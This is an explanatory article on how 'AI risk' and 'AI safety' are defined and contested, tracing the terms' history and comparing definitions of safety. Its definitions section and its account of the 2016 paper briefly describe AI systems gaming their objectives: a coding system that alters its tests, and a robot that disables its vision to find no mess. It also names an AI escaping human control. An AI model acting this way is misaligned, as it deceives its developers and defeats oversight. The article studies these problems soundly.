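# "AI risk" and "AI safety": what the two terms mean and why researchers disagree about them

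## What do "AI risk" and "AI safety" mean?

Researchers, companies and governments use "AI risk" to mean the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and "AI safety" to mean the work of preventing them. A risk is something bad that might happen, such as a chatbot leaking medical records. "Safety" can also mean a property of a system, so an engineer who works in AI safety might say that she wants to make the chatbot safe.

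Formal definitions follow the same pattern. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". They call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, through either malicious misuse or malfunction. A hazard, in their glossary, is any event or activity that could cause harm; the harm is the damage itself. (Safety engineers dispute whether safety is simply low risk.)

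Each term has a broad sense and a narrow one, and people switch between them, often without saying so.

In its broad sense, "AI risk" covers any harm that AI might do. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks, and found that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, sorts these risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, one of which is false or misleading information. In its narrow sense, "AI risk" means the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a well-known statement about this danger, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be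 a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But in the same press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, used the broad sense when he spoke of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment".

"AI safety" similarly has a broad and a narrow meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad reading that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Others reserve the term for work on catastrophes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), for example, uses "AI-Safety community", for convenience, as a label for people concerned with existential threats, and "AI-Ethics community" for people who focus on immediate effects. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, likewise trace AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether a machine far more intelligent than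 people would end humanity.

Another narrow sense of "AI safety" depends on whether the harm is intended, not on how large it is. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and leaves deliberate attacks to "AI security".

A single source can use "risk" broadly and "safety" narrowly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI did harm or nearly did, sorts its entries into the seven MIT domains. One domain, with 261 incidents, is "AI system safety, failures, and limitations"; another, with 219, is discrimination and toxicity. "Risk" here covers all seven domains and "safety" only one, so a racist chatbot would be classified as a risk but not as a safety problem.

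### Neighbouring terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if civilisation later recovered. The definition does include a takeover by AI systems that people could never reverse, even if most people survived it.

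*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Suppose a developer rewards a programming system for passing tests, and the system learns to alter the tests. The system can do the job but uses its skill for something the developer did not want, so it is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues add that "people" may mean the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. The choice matters a great deal, because a system that helps a poisoner is aligned with its user and dangerous to everyone else. For a similar reason, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to treating alignment and safety as the same thing. An engineer who shows that a system does what its makers intended has shown that it meets a requirement, but still has to ask whom it might hurt while doing so.

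In these debates, *AI ethics* usually means a research community rather than moral thinking about AI in general. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), its members gathered around principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and they give particular weight to the experience of the people affected. A standard example is the finding that a health-care algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients for extra care. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro include it among the studies from which the field grew.

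Researchers who take a *sociotechnical* view study an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. The same program for scoring defendants may do much more damage in a court where judges follow the score than in one where they must justify it and the defendant can contest it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) claims that safety is a property of the whole arrangement and that no component has it alone.

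Finally, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish three ways AI can lead to harm. In an *accident*, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *misuse*, a person uses the system to do harm, such as by faking a voice to commit fraud. *Structural* risk arises when AI changes the incentives or conditions under which people act. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made missile submarines easier to track, a government that feared losing its own might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if every system worked properly and nobody misused one.

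The routes can overlap in a single event. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineering might have prevented the accident, and so might a change in the pressures on the engineers.

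### Five cases

Five cases show how much the choice of sense matters. A court uses a tool that overestimates how likely defendants from one ethnic group are to reoffend. A self-driving car hits someone. A chatbot helps a terrorist make a biological weapon. Companies cause mass unemployment by replacing workers with AI. A very capable AI system escapes human control, and people have no clear way to regain control. In the table, the narrow sense of "AI safety" is the catastrophic one.

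| Case | "AI risk", broad: any harm | "AI risk", narrow: existential | "AI safety", broad: work against any harm | "AI safety", narrow: work against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentencing tool | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car crash | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI help with a bioweapon | Yes | Only if the attack could destroy or permanently cripple humanity | Yes | Yes |
| Mass unemployment | Yes | No, unless it led to an irreversible collapse | Yes | Usually not |
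| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every case in the table counts under the broad senses, so the disputes are about the other two columns. A "no" there means that a person who uses the term narrowly would put the problem under another heading, such as road safety or AI ethics. It does not mean that the harm is unreal or minor.

The narrow senses of the two terms are similar but not identical. Silva and Oduro take their definition of "AI safety" from the policies of leading AI companies, and it covers AI help with biological weapons. But a biological attack that killed a million people, though a catastrophe, would not be an "AI risk" for someone who uses that term only for existential risk, because humanity would survive.

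The table's "yes" for unemployment holds if safety means a field of work, but is doubtful if it means a property of a system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count work on economic harms as AI safety research. Bengio and colleagues discuss effects on jobs at length as a "systemic" risk, roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural, but they define a safe system only in terms of misuse and malfunction. Under that definition, a program that flawlessly does the work of a thousand clerks, and so puts them out of work, can count as safe, even though Bengio and colleagues class its effect on the clerks as an AI risk in the same document.

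If "narrow" instead means *unintended harm only*, the last column changes. The car crash now counts, and so does the sentencing tool if nobody meant it to discriminate. Loss of control still counts, but the terrorist's chatbot no longer does, because somebody intended the harm. Two people who both say they use "AI safety" narrowly may therefore agree about only one or two of the five cases.

### Why the boundary matters

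It would help if people said which sense they mean, but the choice of label also has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field shape what its members read, whom they work with, and which of them politicians and journalists treat as experts. If a government seeks advice from "AI safety experts" and uses the term in the catastrophic sense, it probably won't invite a specialist in biased sentencing tools.

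Safety and ethics papers also tend to appear in different places. Most of the measured evidence on this compares AI safety with AI ethics, not "AI risk" with "AI safety". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took their ethics papers from two conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES). They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 they counted as safety, 97.1% had appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences in the sample. They acknowledge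 that this separation depends partly on their own rules, which classified most work on social bias in language models as ethics.

The label can also determine when a company acts. Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities in a model that should trigger extra precautions. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. A typical framework could therefore halt the release of a model that proved useful to bioterrorists, but the company would need another process to catch a model that treated Black defendants worse.

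The effect of the definitions on funding is harder to determine. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a continuing struggle between the two communities over attention and funding, including arguments about who does "real" safety work and which problems deserve grants, but they don't measure how much any definition has changed funding.

### Words, facts and priorities

Two people arguing about AI risk or AI safety may be disagreeing about any of several things, and identifying the point of disagreement saves time.

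Some disagreements are about what words mean. Silva and Oduro compared their classification with one that Roytburg and Miller had made of papers from overlapping conferences. The two teams largely agreed on which papers belonged under ethics. Their safety categories differed because Roytburg and Miller had included research on robustness (whether a system keeps working under unusual conditions) and on explaining what systems do. Neither team had misread the papers. A dispute is verbal if it ends when both sides describe the harm or the research without using the label.

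Other disagreements are about facts, especially how likely a catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that superintelligent machines would have no desire to preserve themselves unless someone programmed it into them. If LeCun is right, one common argument for expecting humans to lose control of AI is much weaker. Whether he is right depends on how such machines would behave, not on how "risk" is defined. Bengio and colleagues report a factual disagreement about mass unemployment too, with economists divided over whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones.

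People can also agree on the definitions and the probabilities but disagree about what to do. Suppose two funders both put the chance of an irreversible loss of control at one in a hundred. One funds alignment research because the loss would be so large. The other funds audits of sentencing tools because defendants are going to prison now and he is fairly confident that audits will help. Better forecasts might reduce their disagreement, but wouldn't end it if the funders weigh present and future people differently or differ over how far to trust a small probability of an enormous loss.

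Real arguments tend to mix these. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". His ranking rests partly on a forecast. Silva and Oduro, who quote the remark, reject the ranking and also criticize the vocabulary. They argue that racism against Black people has been catastrophic in the full sense of the word, and that researchers who keep "catastrophe" for future machines have already decided whose suffering counts. Agreeing on a definition would not end this dispute, because the choice of definition is part of the disagreement.

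## How did the two terms come into use?

The fear that machines might surpass their makers is much older than the terms "AI risk" and "AI safety". Samuel Butler wrote about it in 1863, and in 1965 I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a still cleverer one, and so on. A small group of people worried about human extinction was using both terms by about 2012. Machine-learning researchers adopted "AI safety" a few years later in a milder sense, and much of the present confusion dates from then.

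### From "Friendly AI" to "AI risk"

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and called the kind of machine it hoped for "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. His summary uses the word "safe" only in a list of ways the machine might act: "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, explains a Friendly AI as one that on the whole acts for humanity's benefit. That demands more than safety, since a machine that sat in a locked room and did nothing would be safe but not Friendly. The institute at first meant to build advanced AI itself, and only later (Burden et al. are unsure exactly when) turned to the safety problems that such a machine would pose.

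"Risk" was prominent in Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. When he announced the chapter online, he linked to a file called "AIRisk.pdf" and described it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. The danger and the remedy already had separate names, though the remedy was not yet called "safety". The chapter also reached mainstream computer science. A January 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, on Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start. The institute also used longer phrases, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an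 intelligence explosion.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, borrowed "safety" from engineering. Around 2011 he was arguing against "machine ethics", the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he instead proposed "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents". He challenged researchers to build systems that could prove themselves safe even while rewriting themselves into more capable versions. Nobody would set that test for a self-driving car, so he was already using "safety" with very advanced machines in mind. Luke Muehlhauser later interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, and used "AI safety" in a question as the ordinary name of the subject.

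Muehlhauser (2012) had already paired the two terms in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong. The series defined AI risk as the risk of extinction caused by AI, and called the work against it "AI safety efforts". Both terms therefore covered only extinction risk, and a biased sentencing tool would have been neither an AI risk nor a problem for AI safety.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

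In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised. Burden et al. think the publicity may have helped bring money and researchers into the field. They date a new period from shortly afterwards, when researchers added experiments to what had been mostly theory. This work had no obvious name. A 2015 open letter, which eventually had 8,600 signatures, didn't use the word "safety" in its title, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence".

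*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, settled the terminology for many machine-learning researchers. It was written by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about *accidents*, in which a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but a flaw in the design leads the system to do harm that nobody intended.

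"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Two arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong goal. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase in its way (a *negative side effect*), and a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes may disable its own vision so that it finds none (*reward hacking*). Another arises when the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't check it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object (*scalable oversight*). The last two concern learning. While trying out ways to mop, the robot might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (*safe exploration*), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (*robustness to distributional shift*, that is, to conditions unlike those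 in training).

These problems are harder than they sound. An engineer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but it could also damage the sockets or the walls, and she can't list everything. If she instead penalises any change from the room's starting state, the robot would try to stop other people from changing the room too. She could compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but suddenly doing nothing is a bad baseline for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Researchers can study these problems in a simulated room without holding any opinion about superintelligence.

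Amodei and colleagues observed that public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They argued that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. They also noted that public discussions often called the reduction of accident risk "AI safety". They deliberately gave this existing phrase a meaning that people sceptical that AI could cause extinction could accept.

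Yet several of the problems came from people who worried about extinction. Amodei and colleagues wrote that reward hacking generalises the older problem of "wireheading", in which an agent seizes control of its own reward. They credited MIRI with studying wireheading, though "at a more philosophical level". The problem of side effects has a similar origin. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. The robot that breaks the vase is much less powerful but goes wrong for the same reason, since its goal covers one thing and leaves it indifferent to everything else. The paper could therefore appeal to people who feared extinction, as a start on their own problem, and to people who found that fear silly, as good engineering. Amodei and colleagues expected the work to help with risks "both short-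 and long-term".

Their use of "safety" was still fairly narrow. They listed fairness, privacy and the deliberate abuse of AI as related topics that might overlap with accidents, but did not include them in the five problems. Other writers soon defined the term differently. In October 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* applied "AI safety" to both present-day systems and general AI. They thought failures of present-day systems were about as serious as failures of cybersecurity, while failures of general AI would have a fundamentally different impact. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) opens its section on AI safety with the five problems and calls the 2016 article a "landmark paper". According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and others widened the scope of safety, adding the monitoring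 of systems and their effects on society.

### The search for narrower names

People whose main concern was extinction now shared a word with people who wanted reliable robots. They tried several ways to mark the difference.

Some people spoke of "long-term safety", as opposed to "short-term". David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has long worked on existential risk, objects to these terms in a recent essay, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He argues that they grouped AI ethics with preventing car crashes, although the two fields had little to do with each other, and that they implied existential risk was far off. The second objection has become stronger as forecasts have shortened, because somebody who expects dangerous AI within a few years can hardly call the problem long-term.

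"AGI safety" is narrower than "AI safety" because it covers only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. But which harms it covers isn't clear from the name. In the comments on an earlier post by Krueger, *A note on terminology*, one researcher said he used "AGI safety" for accidents only. By his definition, AGI safety would have succeeded even if an evil person used AGI to kill everyone. He admitted that this sounded odd and compared it to "nuclear weapons safety", which doesn't cover an authorised launch.

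Nate Soares of MIRI disliked the word "safety" even in "AGI safety". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, posted as So8res (2022), he complained that people took the word to mean that a harmless but useless machine would be a victory, or that nobody should ever take a risk. He wanted AI to make the long-run future go well, and avoiding mass killing was only part of that. The older distinction between a Friendly AI and a confined one is similar. By his own low standard, an AGI was "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought that anyone who could meet this standard with a useful AGI would have already solved most of the problem.

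Soares preferred "alignment". Stuart Russell had written about the "value alignment problem" in November 2014, and around the same time MIRI was calling a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. Yudkowsky used the word from about 2015. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had blogged about "AI control" but switched to "AI alignment" in 2017 at MIRI's suggestion. A newsletter and a new web forum adopted the name in 2018.

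A commenter on *A note on terminology* quotes Yudkowsky's case for the change. He argued that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because a bridge that falls down is simply a bad bridge. In the same way, pointing a machine at good outcomes should be part of building it, and he thought "AI safety" made this sound like an extra. One LessWrong user had gathered that Yudkowsky and others favoured "alignment" because "safety" had come to include ethical and security concerns unrelated to extinction, and wondered whether anybody outside their circle agreed. Another user, a teacher at Smith College, much preferred "AI safety" because people new to the subject could understand it.

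The meaning of "alignment" also broadened. Yudkowsky had defined it as the study of how to develop advanced machines so that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano objected that this definition covered practically everything, including AI ethics and much ordinary AI research, since most researchers believe their work leads to good outcomes. He wanted to reserve the term for the problem of getting a system to *try* to do what its operators want.

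The word "alignment" then gained a commercial use with language models, a change Krueger describes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could translate the names of fruit if the user started a bilingual list for it to continue, but it didn't follow instructions. Developers used alignment techniques to make such models follow instructions, and "alignment" came to mean little more than getting a model to do what people want. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

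The term "existential safety" refers explicitly to existential risk. Krueger and Andrew Critch used it in the title of their 2020 report, known as ARCHES, and Critch has said that they chose it over "AI safety" because "AI safety" was a euphemism. In a discussion of *Don't call it AI alignment*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI called "AGI existential safety" the most popular of the relatively unambiguous terms. Burden et al. define existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to or greater than human extinction in moral significance, and they apply the name to a history that begins with Alan Turing, decades before the name existed. The term is also ambiguous, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, and people tend to shorten it to "AI safety", which removes the reference to existential risk.

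The bluntest proposal was "AI notkilleveryoneism". MIRI (2023) published a post in March that referred to "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". By the end of April, someone had replied with a post titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb". The name clearly excludes smaller harms such as a car crash, but few people would want to use it professionally, and it has mostly remained a joke among people who already know the argument.

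Christiano has suggested a simple division that keeps most of these words. "AI safety" would mean reducing the harm that AI does, "existential safety" would mean reducing the risk of existential catastrophe, and "alignment" would mean one technical problem that is relevant to both. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on many people agreeing to follow it.

### Krueger's account

Krueger says that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include problems like preventing self-driving cars from crashing. In his account, the broadening worked so well that they needed new names, but "AI safety" has now come back as shorthand for existential safety, although it also covers other concerns. *A note on terminology*, from about early 2023, similarly describes the term as a "somewhat successful bid for more mainstream acceptance"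 that then led to dilution. Krueger knows the period well, and Amodei and colleagues thanked him for detailed feedback on their paper. However, he isn't a neutral source, because he helped to promote one of the replacement names.

The date needs correcting. Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser were using "AI safety" years before 2015. What changed in 2015 and 2016 was who used it.

The motive is harder to establish. Amodei and colleagues said they avoided extreme scenarios for the sake of precision, and they didn't mention respectability. But they thanked several people known for their concern about existential risk, and Christiano was working partly on a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. These ties are consistent with Krueger's story, but equally consistent with a simpler one, in which researchers who took extinction seriously also thought that experiments with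 cleaning robots made better science than speculation. Both explanations could be true, of different people or of the same person.

There is better evidence that the term "AI safety" was diluted. When Krueger joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute as a research director, his counterpart, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. A few months before Soares's complaint of October 2022, Adam Scholl had proposed the word *Safetywashing*, on the model of "greenwashing", for companies that misleadingly present their work as good for alignment. He had in mind a firm that was training AI to operate every piece of software in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl's worry is different from Krueger's, because Gal used "safety" for a wider range of harms, while the firm, as Scholl saw it, used the word to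 sell a product that might make the worst harm more likely. People worried about extinction were not the only ones to make Scholl's complaint, since one commenter remembered hearing "safety-washing" often while working in AI ethics in 2018.

Krueger's two versions also differ on the origin of "alignment". In the 2023 version, the new term was needed because "safety" had been diluted. In the later essay, "alignment" appeared at around the same time as "safety". The dates support the later essay, because Russell and MIRI were using "alignment" by the end of 2014, well before the 2016 paper could have diluted "safety". Dilution may still help explain why "alignment" caught on. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" had since overtaken it.

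Krueger's claim that "safety" has returned to its old meaning is only partly right. The companies' safety frameworks focus on catastrophes, but the *International AI Safety Report* covers much else, as he points out. He adds that opponents now associate "AI safety" with left-wing politics, and that some organisations have switched to the term "AI security" as a result.

### The Statement on AI Risk

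The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, is the best single example of the narrow senses coming back together. Its title uses "AI risk" much as Muehlhauser did in 2012, since the 22-word statement is about extinction, and the organisation that wants to prevent extinction has "AI safety" in its name. Neither term appears in the sentence itself, which uses the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI", so people could sign it without agreeing on what either term means. Krueger had suggested using a single sentence because it could attract wider agreement than a long letter.

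More than a hundred professors of AI signed the statement, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been the lead writer of the 2016 paper, which urged researchers to discuss accidents without extreme scenarios. Peter Norvig, Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow, who are thanked in that paper, also signed. A person can think extinction a poor subject for experiments and still think it a real danger. But the two documents had different purposes, since the 2016 paper let researchers talk about safety without mentioning extinction, while the Center said it wanted to make extinction easier to talk about.

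One commenter on *A note on terminology* had argued that this was the only lasting solution. He wrote that anyone who wants a mainstream word that reliably means catastrophic risk has to make the idea of catastrophic risk mainstream first, and should expect the word to be watered down in the meantime. That happened almost at once. When reporters asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the statement, she said that to seize the opportunities of AI "we must first mitigate its risks", which could equally have referred to problems such as biased sentencing tools.

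## Is safety simply the absence of risk?

In everyday speech "safe" is the opposite of "risky", and many official definitions treat the words the same way. On this view, an engineer can make a system safer only by making harm from it less likely or less severe. But some philosophers and safety engineers think two systems can pose the same estimated risk without being equally safe.

### Official definitions

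The European Union's AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report* define risk in almost the same words, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. Analysts usually multiply them to get the *expected harm*, so a one-in-ten chance of 50 deaths has an expected harm of five deaths. *The Concepts of Risk and Safety* (Möller, 2012) discusses the common claim that expected harm is the correct measure of risk.

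ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and it depends on whose objectives are considered. If a chatbot might either double a company's sales or ruin its reputation, both possibilities count as risk for the company. But if the chatbot hurts people whose welfare isn't among the company's objectives, and the company never suffers for it, the company could follow this definition and still ignore the harm to those people.

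ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, defined safety in its 1999 edition as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The 2014 edition replaced "unacceptable" with "not tolerable", and explained that a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a particular context, based on society's current values. Neither definition requires zero risk, so a kitchen knife can be safe even though people cut themselves with knives every day.

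Guide 51 therefore makes safety depend on a judgement about what is acceptable. Two engineers could agree on how often a self-driving car will crash but disagree about whether it is safe. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that people accept far more deaths from cars than from commercial aircraft. If the public began to expect of cars what it expects of planes, today's cars would no longer count as safe, even though they hadn't changed. It also matters who makes the judgement, because when a developer sets its own limit, "our model is safe" may mean only that the developer has accepted the risk.

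A post on the Alignment Forum, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, ties safety to standards even more closely. Its title implies that nobody can call a system safe without first deciding what would make it unsafe. One commenter objected that removing the safety standard met by a metal rod in a car would not weaken the rod or make the car less safe. But the commenter thought that using a rod without such a standard would be "quite dumb". The standard gives a driver a reason to trust the rod, even though it doesn't make the rod stronger.

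It is especially hard to judge what risk is acceptable when the harm is permanent. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that an ordinary system can be reliable enough for people to accept the remaining risk, but that even one existential catastrophe is intolerable. They measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes a catastrophe ten times less likely and lets civilisation last ten times longer on average. This is a good reason to keep improving reliability, but it is less helpful for deciding when a system is safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika also hold that zero risk is impossible for real systems. If no existential risk is acceptable, then under Guide 51's definition no system that poses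 any such risk could count as safe.

### Is safety more than the opposite of risk?

The main objection to defining safety as the absence of risk comes from Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson. In their 2006 paper, "Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk", they argued that safety depends both on how low the risk is and on how well it has been estimated.

Suppose two bridges each have an estimated one-in-a-million chance of collapsing this year. Engineers based one estimate on decades of records from hundreds of bridges of the same design. The other bridge uses a new material, and its estimate is little more than a guess. Most people would call the first bridge safer, even though the estimated risks are equal. Möller and his colleagues conclude that safety must take account of *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain.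 In his doctoral thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), Möller builds this uncertainty into a concept of safety for decision-makers.

The risk researcher Terje Aven replied in 2009 that safety is the antonym of risk on some understandings of risk. If "risk" includes uncertainty about what will happen, and not just an estimated probability, then the new bridge is riskier and safety is still the opposite of risk. The dispute is therefore partly about what "risk" means. But the AI Act's definition of risk mentions only probability and severity, so the objection still applies to anyone who takes safety to be the opposite of risk in that sense.

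The metal rod suggests a harder problem. Suppose engineers test the new bridge for a year and find that their guess was right. Möller and his colleagues would apparently have to say that the bridge has become safer, although the bridge itself hasn't changed. This sounds odd, but people use "safe" both to describe a bridge and to say whether others can rely on it. The tests matter for the second use, because they make a big difference to whether a mayor should open the road.

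*Positive Safety*, a study of public spaces, objects that defining safety as the opposite of risk or as the absence of accidents describes it indirectly, by what happens when it is missing. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has proposed studying how people succeed under varying conditions as well as how things go wrong. That would help in a hospital, where staff avoid accidents every day by adapting, but it is less obviously useful for a danger that has never occurred.

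### Uncertainty in machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies the argument to AI. It defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold, so it is a mistake, but not unsafe, for a website to show a reader a dull news story.

Developers usually train a model by minimising its average error on a set of examples:

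R(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here *h* is the model, *m* is the number of examples, and *L* is the penalty for answering *h*(*x*) when the right answer is *y*. Statisticians call this average the "empirical risk". If there are enough examples and they resemble the cases the model will handle in use, a low average means a low expected error.

Varshney objects that those conditions often fail where people could get hurt. A hospital might train a model on adults and then use it on children. Rare diseases may hardly appear in the training examples, so the model's answers about them depend on assumptions built into its design. If doctors use the model on only a handful of patients, they need to know how badly it could do on any one of them, not just how well it does on average. The penalty *L* also usually measures how wrong an answer is, not whether the mistake killed someone.

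Varshney takes his remedies from older branches of engineering. Just as an airship's designer can remove a hazard by using a gas other than hydrogen, a model's designer can exclude information that has no causal connection with the outcome. A model can also fail safely, as an electrical fuse does, by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Models usually decline when their confidence is low, but their confidence means very little in cases unlike anything in their training. Varshney therefore recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features.

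Varshney and Alemzadeh also treat fairness as a kind of safety margin. A developer could require that the risk of harm to a protected group be no more than 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. The biased sentencing tool would then be a safety problem by an engineer's definition, without any argument about whether AI ethics belongs to AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the name "Engineering Conception" for the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Much published research deals with engineering problems of this sort. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that the largest group concerned noisy data and unusual cases.

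### Three systems compared

Suppose system A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 10 units of harm, and system B has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing 100,000 units. Both have an expected harm of 0.01. System C could also do 100,000 units of harm, but we know only that the probability is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, so C's expected harm is between 0.0001 and 1.

| Definition | A compared with B | C compared with B |
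|---|---|---|
| Safety as low expected harm | Equally safe | Equally safe only if the analyst uses 1 in 10 million as a single best guess for C |
| Safety as being unlikely to cause harm (*International AI Safety Report*) | B is safer, because harm is 10,000 times less likely | Unknown: harm from C may be 100 times less likely or 100 times more likely |
| Risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives (ISO 31000) | Depends on the objectives | Depends on the objectives, but the wider uncertainty can itself count against C |
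| Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk (Guide 51) | Depends on what people accept | Depends on what people accept, and on where C lies in its range |
| Möller, Hansson and Peterson | Equal expected harm | C is less safe |
| Varshney and Alemzadeh | Equal expected harm, but A raises no safety issue if 10 units is below the threshold for harm | C is less safe |

Only the definition based on expected harm can make all three equally safe, and only if the analyst replaces C's range of probabilities with its midpoint in powers of ten, 1 in 10 million. Doing so ignores his uncertainty about C. If he thinks C's probability is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of the range, the average is about 1 in 920,000, because the highest probabilities dominate it. C's expected harm is then 0.11, eleven times as high as B's.

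Some decision theorists would say the analyst can solve this problem by turning his uncertainty into a probability and then calculating as usual. Varshney mentions this position but doesn't accept it. The two sides would still disagree about a system whose average, calculated this way, equaled B's.

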